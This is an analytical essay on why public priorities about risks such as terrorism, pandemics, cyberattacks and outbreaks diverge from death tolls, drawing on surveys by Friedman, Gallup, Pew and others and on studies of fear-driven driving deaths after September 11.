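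Terrorism scored 0.48 for harm, 0.84 for unfairness and 0.85 for responsibility. The priority predicted from these scores was 0.79, and the actual priority score was 0.80. The next table compares these predictions with ones based on perceived harm alone. Both sets are calculated from Friedman's published figures.

| Risk | Actual priority | Predicted from harm alone | Predicted from all three judgments |
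|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Pandemics and plagues | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Second-hand smoke | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The formula fits terrorism and pandemics almost perfectly, but it fits second-hand smoke badly. Respondents ranked second-hand smoke 13th for unfairness but gave it a low priority. They may have thought smoking bans had already dealt with it, or that more money would not help. Friedman did not measure whether people thought spending would work because he considered that belief almost impossible to separate from their priorities.

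### Whether values or feelings drive priorities

Friedman probably understates how much the size of a threat matters. The coefficient of 0.11 comes from a model that also controls for how much people worry about a risk, how bad a disastrous year could be and whether the risk is growing. If people worry about cancer because it kills so many, controlling for worry hides part of the death toll's influence. In the three-judgment version, the coefficient for harm rises to 0.29, still smaller than the other two. Perceived harm by itself explains about a third of the variation in priorities.

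The death toll also affects people's value judgments. In a follow-up survey, Friedman asked 500 people why they had considered one risk more unfair than another, or more of a government responsibility. For unfairness, the main reason people gave most often was that victims can't control their exposure (21 percent), followed by the number of people the risk affects (16 percent). For government responsibility, the most common main reason was the number of people affected (22 percent). Deliberate harm was the main reason for only 10 percent of the unfairness judgments, but it could apply only to a minority of comparisons because most of the 100 risks have no culprit.

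It is also hard to tell whether values come before feelings. Worry and unfairness had a correlation of 0.80 across the 100 risks, and worry on its own predicted spending priority slightly better than unfairness did (0.84 and 0.82). Perhaps people worry about terrorism because they find it so unjust. Or an image of a burning building may frighten them first, and they then give a pollster the answer about fairness that fits their fear. Friedman concedes that voters may use judgments of fairness to justify policies they support for other reasons.

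He argues that people who adjusted their answers to fit their policy preferences would also have exaggerated the harm from terrorism, but respondents didn't do this. This is a good reply for deaths, but it works less well for fairness. Respondents who exaggerate the unfairness of terrorism can't be proved wrong, as they could be if they claimed that it kills more people than diabetes, so fairness is the safer reason to give if they want to justify a priority they already hold.

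The survey creates a different problem for Sunstein because perceived and actual deaths correlated at 0.82, which leaves little room for availability to distort people's beliefs. When one risk killed 10,000 times as many people as another, respondents identified the deadlier one more than 80 percent of the time. Friedman also points out that people would have to overestimate terrorism deaths enormously for that error to explain the priority terrorism gets. Even a voter who thought that terrorists killed 10,000 Americans a year would be putting the toll well below that of falls, which killed about 33,000 and get little political attention.

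This objection is weaker against probability neglect than against availability. Sunstein defines probability neglect in terms of how much weight people give to probability, although Friedman groups it with the biases that distort people's estimates of a danger's size. Someone can know that an attack is very unlikely and still ignore this when deciding what the government should do. That person would answer Friedman's questions the same way his respondents did. The survey therefore can't distinguish a voter who believes on reflection that murder deserves a stronger response from one who is too frightened to care about the odds.

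One comparison within the survey comes closer to isolating the effect of a villain. Biological terrorism and pandemics both involve germs, and respondents thought each had killed similarly few Americans, yet they ranked biological terrorism 14th for spending and pandemics 37th. Both accounts predict this difference, since an attacker makes the harm seem more unfair and also provokes outrage. But respondents also thought biological terrorism could do slightly more harm in a disastrous year, which may explain part of the difference.

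Experiments would be better evidence. Researchers could describe the same outbreak to all participants, tell half of them that someone had released the germ deliberately, and ask how much the government should spend on preventing another. The study of radon and nuclear waste did something similar, but it measured how threatened people felt, not how much they wanted the government to spend. People felt more threatened by one source of radiation than the other even when the stated risk was the same, which suggests that outrage can affect perceptions of danger too and that Friedman may separate facts from values too neatly.

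All of this evidence on pandemics also predates COVID-19. In 2017 most Americans had never lived through a pandemic that closed schools and filled hospitals, so they had no reason to be angry about how officials handled one.

### Whether a priority that ignores the death toll is a mistake

Experts who rank risks by annual deaths are making a value judgment that every death counts equally, which many people reject for good reasons. Friedman calculates that between 2004 and 2013 about 64 motorcyclists died each year per 100,000 registered motorcycles, while terrorists killed about 0.004 people per 100,000 Americans. The rate for motorcyclists was roughly 16,000 times as high. A voter can know this and still want the government to spend more on stopping terrorists, because motorcyclists accept the risk of riding.

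An event can also matter for reasons besides the deaths it causes. Slovic and colleagues cite the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It killed nobody at the time, and they expected it to cause few if any cancer deaths, but it greatly damaged the nuclear industry. They suggest that an accident alarms people partly because it is a warning of future trouble. A terrorist attack can be a similar warning, since its organizers may try again.

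Voters' values still have to be consistent, which gives some way of checking them. Friedman cites an estimate that the United States spends more than $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism. Suppose this prevents 1,000 deaths a year, equivalent to another September 11 every three years. Each prevented death then costs $100 million. A voter who would spend at most $10 million to prevent an ordinary accidental death would have to consider a death from terrorism ten times as bad to support the spending to prevent deaths alone. Some voters might accept that ratio, especially if the spending also prevents economic damage, but others might find that they don't value those deaths so differently.

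People also make mistakes by their own standards. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy gas in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think this almost certainly increased their overall risk of death, because driving is dangerous. If these drivers simply wanted to stay alive, a special concern about murder can't justify the trip. Sunstein and Zeckhauser accept, however, that visible security measures can be worthwhile partly because they reduce fear.

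The main difficulty with pandemics is estimating how many deaths to expect. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. If such a pandemic comes once a century, the average is about 10,000 deaths a year, roughly the toll of birth defects, which ranked 30th on Friedman's list of actual deaths. By that estimate, respondents in 2017 ranked pandemics only slightly too low, at 37th. If one comes every 30 years, the average is about 33,000 deaths a year, as many as opioids caused in 2015, and pandemics would rank about 20th even by number of deaths alone.

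## Public concern about terrorism, cyberattacks and war

In Friedman's survey, conducted in a single summer, terrorism ranked third among 100 risks as a priority for federal spending. Gallup has polled Americans on their worry about terrorism since 1995, long enough to check whether that worry falls when terrorists kill fewer people.

### Worry and deaths since 2001

On the night of September 11, 2001, 58 percent of Americans told Gallup that they were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. The share was 59 percent in early October and 35 percent by late November. It has never returned to the 24 percent of April 2000, the last reading before the attacks.

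The table compares these polls with the number of people terrorists killed in the United States. The death rate for 2002–2017 is a rough calculation from *Public Opinion and Counterterrorism Policy* (2018), a Cato Institute study by John Mueller and Mark Stewart. They count about 100 people killed by Islamist terrorists since September 11 and about half as many by right-wing terrorists.

| Period | Very or somewhat worried (%) | Terrorism deaths in the US |
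|---|---|---|
| April 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing | 42 | at least 168 that year |
| September–November 2001 | 35 to 59 | nearly 3,000 that year |
| 2002–2017 | 28 to 51 | about 9 a year |
| 2021 and 2026 | 36 and 37 | about 14 a year since 2020 |

After 2001, worry about terrorism rose and fell mostly with events that killed few or no people on American soil. It reached 48 percent in February 2003, as the government prepared to invade Iraq, and fell to 28 percent the following January, weeks after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. It was 47 percent after the London bombings of July 2005. The highest reading since 2001 was 51 percent in December 2015, after Islamic State gunmen attacked Paris and a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California.

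Other questions show a clearer decline. The share of Americans who call international terrorism a critical threat fell from 91 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2025, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion* (2025). The share naming terrorism as the country's top problem fell furthest, from 46 percent in October 2001 to less than 1 percent in August 2026, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). The war with Iran may have reversed a little of the decline. Rasmussen Reports' *More See Foreign Terrorism as Threat Now* found in October 2026 that voters had become more concerned about foreign attacks.

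Older Americans worry much more about terrorism than younger ones. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (2025), 78 percent of people aged 65 and over called terrorism a major threat, compared with 42 percent of adults under 30. Memories of the 2001 attacks could explain the gap, although older people also tend to follow the news more closely. But those memories can't fully explain the high threat ratings, because 84 percent of Americans already called international terrorism a critical threat in 1998.

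### Why worry outlasted the deaths

About 40 percent of Americans went on worrying about terrorism, although Mueller and Stewart expected fear to fade for several reasons. The second wave of attacks that officials predicted never came. Rudy Giuliani, New York's mayor in 2001, recalled that every security expert had expected "dozens and dozens" more. American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, but this raised confidence in the government's efforts for only a few months. Most of the would-be terrorists whom police arrested in the United States were incompetent. Officials also made fewer alarming predictions, and journalists paid less attention to terrorism for most of the period.

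Mueller and Stewart consider whether reminders of terrorism help explain the public's fear of it. More than 100 small plots came to light after 2001, and press reports focused more on what the plotters hoped to destroy, such as the Brooklyn Bridge, than on what they could have done. Guards and barriers can also remind people of the danger they are meant to prevent. Another possible explanation is that attacks seem random. Mueller and Stewart compare fear of terrorism to playing the lottery in reverse, because people who think anyone could be next may feel that their own chances are as bad as anyone else's.

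Their preferred explanation is that Americans see Islamist terrorism as part of a hidden foreign conspiracy. In the 1970s the United States had 60 to 70 terrorist incidents a year, mostly bombings. These killed 72 people over the decade but did not cause lasting dread. Most of the attackers were domestic. After an American bombed Oklahoma City in 1995, the share of Americans worried about terrorism fell from 42 percent to 24 percent within five years.

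They find a closer parallel in the fear of American communists. About 40 percent of the public considered domestic communists a great or very great danger in 1954. The share barely fell over the next ten years and was still 30 percent in the mid-1970s, though press coverage of them had fallen to zero. If this is right, news coverage may be needed to start a fear but not to sustain it, which would limit how much agenda-setting can explain.

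There is little evidence for a foreign conspiracy, mainly one bombing and one historical parallel. The idea also fits recent public opinion less well. In a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 33 percent of respondents named domestic terrorism as the largest threat to the safety of average Americans and only 20 percent named foreign terrorism, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll finds Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign threats* (2026). The most common answer, at 42 percent, was random violence such as mass shootings.

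A simpler possibility is that people's answers to questions about worry barely depend on probability. Mueller and Stewart found that Americans were about as worried about becoming a victim of terrorism as about violent crime or gun violence, although by their figures homicide is roughly 200 times as likely as terrorism to kill an American. Probability neglect would produce this result, but so would taking the question to be about how awful the event would be.

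Mueller and Stewart conclude that officials can do little, if anything, to reduce the fear. *Putting Terror in Its Place*, a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Ohio State, suggests that information can reduce it. After the researchers gave Americans facts about the risk of terrorism relative to other risks, fear of terrorism and demand for action against it both dropped sharply, to roughly their levels before September 11, and were still that low two weeks later.

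This result is important evidence that people misjudge risks. If voters gave terrorism priority only because they find murder especially unjust, learning how rare terrorism is shouldn't change what they want the government to do. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but that is less likely to explain a change that lasted two weeks. Participants may also have taken the facts partly as a sign that experts consider terrorism a minor problem. And they didn't see the week of front-page stories that would raise their concern after a real attack.

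### Whether a low death toll should reassure people

Few deaths might mean that the danger was always small, or that the country's defenses are working. Zhao Tingting (2026), writing in China Youth Daily about the same Reuters/Ipsos poll, reported that more than 60 percent of respondents thought the government's response to September 11 had reduced the risk of a similar attack at least somewhat. If they are right, the low number of deaths is partly a result of those defenses and doesn't show that the public worries too much.

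Mueller and Stewart reply that a capable enemy would have left more traces. By their account, more than two billion foreigners entered the country legally between 2001 and 2018, yet no al Qaeda or Islamic State cells appeared. They add that large attacks were rare throughout the developed world in the decade after the London bombings, though Anders Breivik's murder of 77 people in Norway in 2011 was an exception. Security may still have prevented attacks, since border checks may have discouraged capable attackers from trying and other rich countries also tightened their security. But the plotters whom the police caught were incompetent, which is a reason to doubt that security prevented many disasters.

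People may also have the worst case in mind. No attack on the scale of September 11 has struck the United States in the 25 years since, but 25 years is a short record for such a rare event. If the chance of such an attack were 11 percent a year, or about one every nine years, the chance of going 25 years without one would be 0.89^25, or about 5 percent. Much higher rates are therefore unlikely, but a rate of one every 25 or 50 years is consistent with the record.

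Even one attack like September 11 every nine years would kill an average of about 330 people a year, as many as heart disease kills in four hours. Worry about the worst case is easier to defend if people are thinking of something far larger, such as a nuclear bomb in a city. Mueller and Stewart answer that terrorists have struggled to make even chemical weapons. This suggests that a nuclear attack is less likely, but it doesn't provide the probability needed to calculate the expected loss.

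Critics also object to comparing terrorism with ordinary accidents. Mueller and Stewart calculate that an American is more likely to drown in a bathtub (1 in 950,000 a year) than to die in a terrorist attack (1 in 4 million). In a separate article on terrorism and bathtubs, they list the objections they have met. One is that terrorism undermines trust and openness in a way that accidents don't, and another is that bathtubs are useful. A third is that terrorism is especially damaging in a democracy because politicians have to respond to the fear it creates. That damage is real, but it isn't evidence that the fear is justified, because it results from the fear.

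### Road deaths after September 11

Fear of terrorism may have caused deaths. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, which is much more dangerous over the same distance. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tried to estimate how many died as a result by comparing fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years. He estimated 353 additional road deaths, more than the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes.

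Gigerenzer extended the comparison to a full year in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). Traffic on interstate highways had increased, and the number of fatal crashes was above the earlier average in every month. His new estimate of about 1,500 deaths is more than three times the number killed in all terrorist attacks on American soil since 1975 other than September 11 and Oklahoma City.

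The estimate is hard to confirm because 1,500 extra deaths would be an increase of less than 4 percent on the roughly 42,000 road deaths the United States had each year at the time. Small changes in the weather, the economy or drinking habits could produce or hide an increase that size, and an average of the previous five years doesn't allow for them.

Researchers who tried to account for other influences on road deaths disagree about the effect of the attacks. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, in *Driving Fatalities After 9/11* (2009), adjusted for weather and other conditions and estimated a larger effect of 327 additional road deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in all. In *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (2009), Jenny Su and colleagues found no nationwide increase in driving or road deaths that they could attribute to the attacks. They did find more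 road deaths in the Northeast, along with more drivers in fatal crashes cited for alcohol or drugs, and attributed both to stress among people living near the attacks.

Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied in *9/11, Act II* (2012) by comparing states. Traffic deaths rose more where driving rose more, and driving rose most in states near New York and in those with many highways. This supports the original explanation, though stress could also account for some of the deaths near New York. Mueller and Stewart's estimate that the toll was in the hundreds seems sensible. Some of those deaths may have had little to do with fear, because longer airport lines also made driving more attractive for short trips.

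### The Chinese balloon and Salt Typhoon

The public reacted very differently to two Chinese intelligence operations, though neither killed anyone. In late January 2023 a high-altitude balloon drifted into American airspace. People in Montana saw it on February 1, and the Pentagon said the next day that it was tracking a surveillance balloon that posed no military or physical threat to people on the ground. A fighter jet shot it down off South Carolina on February 4. In June a Pentagon spokesman said the balloon had not collected intelligence while crossing the country, although NBC News had reported in April that it picked up electronic signals from military sites.

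The other operation, which investigators call Salt Typhoon, became public in the fall of 2024. Hackers working for the Chinese government had broken into the networks of American telephone companies. The FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. In December, the White House said the hackers had broken into nine companies. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called it the worst telecom hack in the nation's history.

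By these official accounts, Salt Typhoon did much more damage, but the balloon drew a far more dramatic public response. The balloon dominated the national news for days, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and the House of Representatives condemned China by a vote of 419 to 0. Salt Typhoon led to hearings and a recommendation that Americans use encrypted messaging. Measuring the difference in attention would require matched counts of articles and web searches.

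Polls on China give only weak evidence of how the public felt about the balloon and the Salt Typhoon hack. Pew found that the share of Americans calling China an enemy rose from 25 percent in March 2022 to 38 percent in March 2023, a few weeks after the balloon. But the share had been about a third in January 2022, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine drew attention away from China, so much of the rise was a return to normal. The share then fell from 42 percent in the spring of 2024 to 33 percent in March 2025, after Salt Typhoon. Trump's return to office and the approach of new tariffs could have affected that result, and Pew did not ask specifically about the balloon or the hack in either poll.

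Visibility explains the bigger reaction to the balloon better than a visible victim does. The balloon had no victims, while the Salt Typhoon hackers reportedly targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance during the presidential campaign. Anyone in Billings could photograph the balloon, but a call record looks the same after it is stolen. The balloon story was also simple, and it ended within a week, when a missile brought the balloon down. Reports on Salt Typhoon came out piecemeal over several months, and officials couldn't say for certain that the hackers had gone.

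An earlier cyberattack suggests that visible consequences affect public concern more than the visibility of the attack itself. In May 2021 criminals hacked Colonial Pipeline, which then shut down the main fuel line to the East Coast for several days. Drivers lined up at gas stations across the Southeast, and the hack became a national crisis, though few of those drivers could have explained how the hackers got in.

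Still, the balloon and Salt Typhoon differ in too many ways to settle the matter. A foreign balloon over Montana was new to most people, whereas they had heard about Chinese hacking for years. The hack came to light around a presidential election, which left less room for other news. Politicians could also argue about whether President Biden should have shot the balloon down sooner. Any of these could have produced the difference, even if visibility and a simple story had no effect. A better test would compare dozens of intrusions of known severity to see which features predict the amount of coverage.

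### How Americans rank threats now

Americans take cyberattacks seriously, even though the public reaction to Salt Typhoon was muted. In Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most* (2024), cyberterrorism ranked first of 13 issues, with 79 percent calling it a critical threat. The survey defined it as "the use of computers to cause disruption or fear in society".

Gallup's interviewers read out a list of possible threats to the country's "vital interests" over the next ten years and ask whether each is critical, important but not critical, or not important at all. The Chicago Council asks almost the same question online. *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026) reports the council's latest figure for artificial intelligence, from July 2026. Dashes in the table mean there is no comparable figure.

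| Percent calling it a critical threat | Gallup, February 2021 | Gallup, February 2024 | Chicago Council, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | 82 | 79 | – |
| Iran's nuclear program | 75 | 77 | 51 |
| North Korea's nuclear program | 77 | 73 | 49 |
| International terrorism | 72 | 71 | 55 |
| Infectious diseases | 72 | – | – |
| Climate change | 58 | 49 | 49 |
| Government corruption | – | – | 73 |
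| Artificial intelligence | – | – | 51 (July 2026) |

Many of the figures are much higher in Gallup's polls than in the Chicago Council's. A change between 2024 and 2025 doesn't explain the gap for terrorism, because the council's figure for 2024 was 53 percent. People may be more willing to call something critical when speaking to an interviewer than when filling in a form. A threat's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Terrorism ranks below cyberterrorism and two nuclear programs on Gallup's list, and below corruption and the weakening of American democracy, which Gallup left out, on the Chicago Council's.

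Changing the question has an even larger effect. International terrorism ranked near the bottom of 13 national problems in a Pew survey (Gracia and Shepard, 2026, *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems*). Yet it ranked at the top of 11 foreign policy goals in a Gallup poll taken only about two months earlier (*Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority*).

| What people said about terrorism | Percent | Poll |
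|---|---|---|
| Preventing it is a very important foreign policy goal | 83 | Gallup, February 2026 |
| It is a critical threat to vital interests | 71 | Gallup, February 2024 |
| It is a major threat to the country | 61 | Pew, March 2025 |
| It is a very big problem for the country today | 38 | Pew, April 2026 |
| They worry that they or a relative will be a victim | 37 | Gallup, August 2026 |
| It is the most important problem | less than 1 | Gallup, August 2026 |

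Recent polls can support either the claim that Americans are obsessed with terrorism or the claim that they have forgotten it. The results differ partly because questions about threats over the next ten years prompt people to think about the worst case, while questions about today's problems do not.

Neither Gallup's 2024 list nor the Chicago Council's 2025 list included nuclear war itself. Pollsters usually ask about particular countries' weapons instead. A February 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, found that 52 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about Russia's nuclear program and 49 percent about China's. In the same poll, 49 percent thought the war in Ukraine had increased the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon, down from 71 percent in March 2022, when the question referred to Russia's invasion.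 These answers don't show how likely people think a nuclear war is, or how they would rank it against terrorism.

Americans can also strongly oppose a war without treating it as their main concern. *Americans, Foreign Policy, and the 2026 Midterms* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, 2026) found that in July 2026, 68 percent said the war with Iran had not been worth fighting, but only 2 percent called it the most important issue for their midterm vote. Inflation and the cost of living came first, with 37 percent. The war probably influenced some of those answers, because in another of the council's polls 86 percent said it was bad for the cost of living, while 65 percent said it was bad for national security. Some anger about the war would therefore appear as anger about prices when people are asked about voting issues.

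The ratings for infectious disease are the hardest to reconcile with the death toll. When Gallup interviewed people in February 2021, COVID-19 had killed nearly 500,000 Americans in a year, yet the spread of infectious diseases only tied with international terrorism, at 72 percent. This is partly because Gallup asked about disease "throughout the world" over the next ten years, and vaccines had just arrived. But the pandemic had raised the figure by only 9 points, from 63 percent in 2016. By February 2022 it was back to 64 percent, while a wave of infections was killing about 2,000 Americans a day.

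## Alarm and harm in outbreaks other than COVID-19

Fear of disease doesn't closely follow the number of deaths either. In 2009 a new H1N1 flu killed about 12,500 Americans, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ebola killed two people in the United States in 2014. Yet nearly the same share of Americans told pollsters in each outbreak that they were worried about their families.

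| Outbreak | What people could know at the time | US deaths | News coverage | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | A flu apparently related to the 1918 virus had spread among soldiers at one base | 1 | Heavy, but without a comparable count | Just over half planned to get a vaccine |
| H1N1, 2009 | A new flu was spreading fast, and early reports from Mexico suggested many deaths | about 12,500 | 408 newspaper articles on the busiest day | 46% concerned about their families |
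| Ebola, 2014 | It killed many patients but spread only through direct contact with body fluids | 2 | Nearly 1,000 television segments in four weeks | 41% worried about exposure |
| Zika, 2016 | It was mild for most adults but probably caused severe birth defects | very few | A surge in February, when health agencies raised the alarm | Wikipedia visits followed national television |

The coverage figures come from different kinds of counts, and the pollsters asked different questions, so only large differences in the table mean much.

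### The swine flu that never spread

In February 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that seemed to be related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 675,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested that the new virus had infected about 230 soldiers on the base, so it could pass from person to person. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Just over half of Americans said they intended to get the shot in a Gallup poll late that summer.

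The epidemic never came. More than 40 million people got the vaccine before officials stopped the program in December because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is usually temporary. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or several hundred in all. About 30 vaccinated people with the syndrome died, so the vaccine probably killed more Americans than the virus did.

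### H1N1 in 2009

The first reports of H1N1, from Mexico in April 2009, made the virus look very deadly. A Harvard poll at the end of that month found that 46 percent of Americans were concerned that they or a close relative would get sick from it within a year.

For *The dynamics of risk perceptions and precautionary behavior* (2010), Ibuka, Chapman and colleagues surveyed 1,290 American adults online between April 28 and May 26, with different respondents each day. Estimates of the chance that swine flu would reach the respondent's community, and of the chance of meeting someone who had it, rose slightly over the month as confirmed cases increased. But later respondents expected fewer deaths, were less interested in a vaccine or preventive drugs, and were willing to pay less for them. Fewer of them said the outbreak had led them to follow the news more closely or search for information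 online.

These trends can be reconciled because the first reports had missed many mild cases in Mexico. As doctors found more of them, the virus began to look both more common and less deadly. Someone who judges a threat by multiplying the probability of infection by its harm could reasonably think infection more likely and still want protection less.

Ibuka and colleagues suggest, on thin evidence, that declining news coverage also reduced people's interest in precautions. American newspapers ran 408 articles on flu on April 30 and only 22 on May 25. The strongest correlation between the day's article count and people's answers was 0.10, which explains about 1 percent of the variation in those answers. Anything else that declined during May would also have correlated with coverage.

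Differences between states fit less well with the idea that people calculate carefully. Residents of states with more cases correctly thought they were more likely to encounter the virus, but they were no more interested in a vaccine or preventive drugs.

The respondents were not panicking. Only about 5 percent had changed social plans, and 2 percent had stayed home from work. The median respondent expected between 100 and 1,000 deaths worldwide, and only about 28 percent expected more than 1,000. Researchers later estimated the first year's toll at 151,700 to 575,400 deaths. The sample was far from perfect, since the survey company invited 45,786 people to get 1,290 responses. It did turn some people away after filling each day's quota. Ibuka and colleagues thought participants might be more concerned than nonparticipants, in which case the public as a whole expected even fewer deaths.

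### Ebola in 2014

American hospitals treated 11 people for Ebola during the West African epidemic, which killed more than 11,000 people. Nine of the 11 had caught it in Africa. The other two were nurses in Dallas who had cared for Thomas Eric Duncan, the first person diagnosed in the United States.

In early October, just after Duncan's diagnosis, 32 percent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were very or somewhat worried that they or a relative would be exposed to Ebola. Two weeks later, after the nurses fell ill, 41 percent were worried. In Gallup's poll that month, 5 percent named Ebola as the country's most important problem, and by then it had killed one person in the United States. In the first half of 2026, hardly anyone named any disease.

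The liberal watchdog Media Matters counted nearly 1,000 segments on Ebola in the evening programs of six television networks during the four weeks before the November midterm elections, and about 50 in the two weeks after. Politicians had campaigned on Ebola, which probably explains part of the drop. There was also less to report, because the last patient then in an American hospital recovered a week after the vote.

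Much of the personal worry was excessive even by what people could know at the time. Doctors had studied Ebola since 1976 and knew that it spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of someone who is sick. The nurses' infections exposed failures in hospital protection but gave no sign of danger to people in shops or on buses. Yet in a Harvard poll that August, 68 percent of respondents thought that Ebola spread easily. Americans' fear therefore rested partly on a mistake about how the disease spreads, which a survey about death tolls would not detect.

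### Zika in 2016

Most of the harm from Zika, a virus spread mainly by mosquitoes, doesn't show up in a count of deaths. Few adults become seriously ill, but infection during pregnancy can severely damage the baby's brain. The 50 states reported about 5,000 cases in 2016, mostly in people who had caught the virus while traveling. Mosquitoes spread it locally only in parts of Florida and Texas. Pregnant women in those areas therefore had far more reason to follow the news than most other Americans did.

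Michele Tizzoni and colleagues tested whether attention followed such differences in risk. They compared reported Zika cases with visits from each state to Wikipedia's pages on Zika, and with news coverage from the Internet Archive's collection of television broadcasts and GDELT, a database of online news. Visits rose and fell at almost the same time across the country, largely matching the timing of national television coverage, and had no significant correlation with the size of the epidemic. Gozzi, Tizzani and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Response to Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe this attention as independent of the real local risk.

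News can also affect attention after the day it appears. Gozzi and colleagues adopted a memory term from the Zika study and put it in this model:

Attention today = a × today's news + b × remembered news + error

They calculate remembered news by adding up earlier coverage, giving a story from k days ago a weight of e^(−k/τ), where τ sets how fast the memory fades. If τ is 10, a story from 10 days ago counts 37 percent as much as one from today, and one from 30 days ago counts 5 percent as much. They estimate a and b from the data. A negative b means that past coverage dampens the response to new coverage, which researchers call attention saturation.

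Wikipedia visits, like web searches, don't show why people were interested, and they can't show whether pregnant women in Miami read more than their neighbors. The study is good evidence that news coverage determines when people look up a disease, but the 2009 survey suggests that people's estimates of their own risk can follow local cases.

### Outbreaks in 2025 and 2026

Four outbreaks have drawn wide attention in the United States since the start of 2025. Of these, measles at home and Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have had by far the most cases.

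| Outbreak | Cases | Deaths | Poll results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measles, United States | over 5,400 in 2026 by mid-November | 3 in 2025 | High confidence in long-standing childhood vaccines |
| Bird flu, United States | 75 from 2024 to November 23, 2026 | 3 | – |
| Hantavirus, cruise ship | 11 worldwide by mid-May 2026 | 3 worldwide | 6 in 10 Utahns at least somewhat concerned |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 12,550 by December 2, 2026 | 6,209 | Much of the US public had no opinion of the government's response |

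Hantavirus drew a lot of concern for a disease with so few cases. In May 2026 the Andes strain, which can pass between people, broke out on the cruise ship MV Hondius. KFF Health News (2026) reported that health officials were monitoring 41 Americans for possible exposure but that the country had no current cases. CDC officials called the risk to the public low and pointed out that hantavirus, unlike COVID-19, had been studied for decades. KSL's *Poll: Utahns concerned about hantavirus outbreak* nonetheless reports that six in ten people in Utah were at least somewhat concerned. The poll covers only one state, though, and people can easily answer "somewhat concerned" without being very worried.

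A national poll, reported in Ipsos' *More people feel threatened by hantavirus than COVID*, suggests less alarm. Few Americans considered hantavirus a high threat, though more said so of hantavirus than of COVID-19. Measured by deaths, COVID-19 was the greater threat, but respondents may have been thinking of how much worse a new outbreak could get.

Some people also falsely blamed the hantavirus outbreak on a deliberate plot or on COVID-19 vaccines, according to KFF's *Hantavirus Outbreak Revives COVID-Era False Health Claims*.

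Measles spread much more widely. The United States had 2,318 confirmed cases by late July 2026, already the most in any year since 1991, according to ABC News' *US measles cases hit 2,318 in 2026, surpassing last year's total* (2026). The CDC's count had reached 5,182 by November 5, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *CDC reports 5,182 confirmed measles cases in the United States in 2026* (2026). CBS News' *The U.S. has lost measles elimination status* reports that the country then lost its elimination status, which requires stopping continuous local spread, after holding it for 26 years.

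Most adults are immune to measles, so they have good reason not to fear it for themselves. In October KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found that supporters of both parties had high confidence in many long-standing childhood vaccines, but that about half of parents wrongly believed that spacing out vaccines is healthier for children. That mistake could matter more than a lack of worry, because delays leave children unprotected for longer. Measles is a much greater danger to babies too young for the vaccine and to unvaccinated children, and a national average of concern is a poor measure of how worried their parents are.

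Bird flu is the clearest case of an outbreak that has harmed few people so far but could become a disaster. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) counts 75 human infections since 2024 and three deaths, with no known spread between people in the United States. Oregon reported one more case two days later, according to Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026). One of the dead was a dairy worker in Washington State. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Influenza A(H5N1)* (2026) describes this as the first reported death linked to infected dairy cattle. WHO rates the risk as low for the general population and low to moderate for people who work with infected animals.

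Experts are more concerned about what the virus could become. Gray (2026), in *Bird flu outbreak raises pandemic concerns as virus spreads across US farms*, reports their warning that bird flu and seasonal flu, circulating at the same time, could produce a new virus that spreads between people. This warning is compatible with a low risk rating, which describes the present virus. A survey question about "worry" would not distinguish people who share the experts' concern about a pandemic from people who mistakenly fear catching bird flu at the supermarket.

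Ebola returned on a scale not seen since the West African epidemic. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the confirmed death toll at 6,209, more than half that of the earlier epidemic. In a June poll by KFF (2026), much of the American public had not formed an opinion of their government's response. This is weak evidence that people were less alarmed than in October 2014, because the outbreak was at an earlier stage in June and a question about the government's performance doesn't measure fear. In the same poll, four in ten said the country was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020. Many people therefore had general worries about disease without a view on this outbreak.

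### Judging alarm in hindsight

Only the 2014 alarm was clearly unreasonable at the time, although the small American death tolls make both it and the 1976 alarm look foolish now. In 1976 nobody knew whether the Fort Dix virus would spread. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the vaccination program for the government in 1978, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of an epidemic ranged from about 2 to 20 percent.

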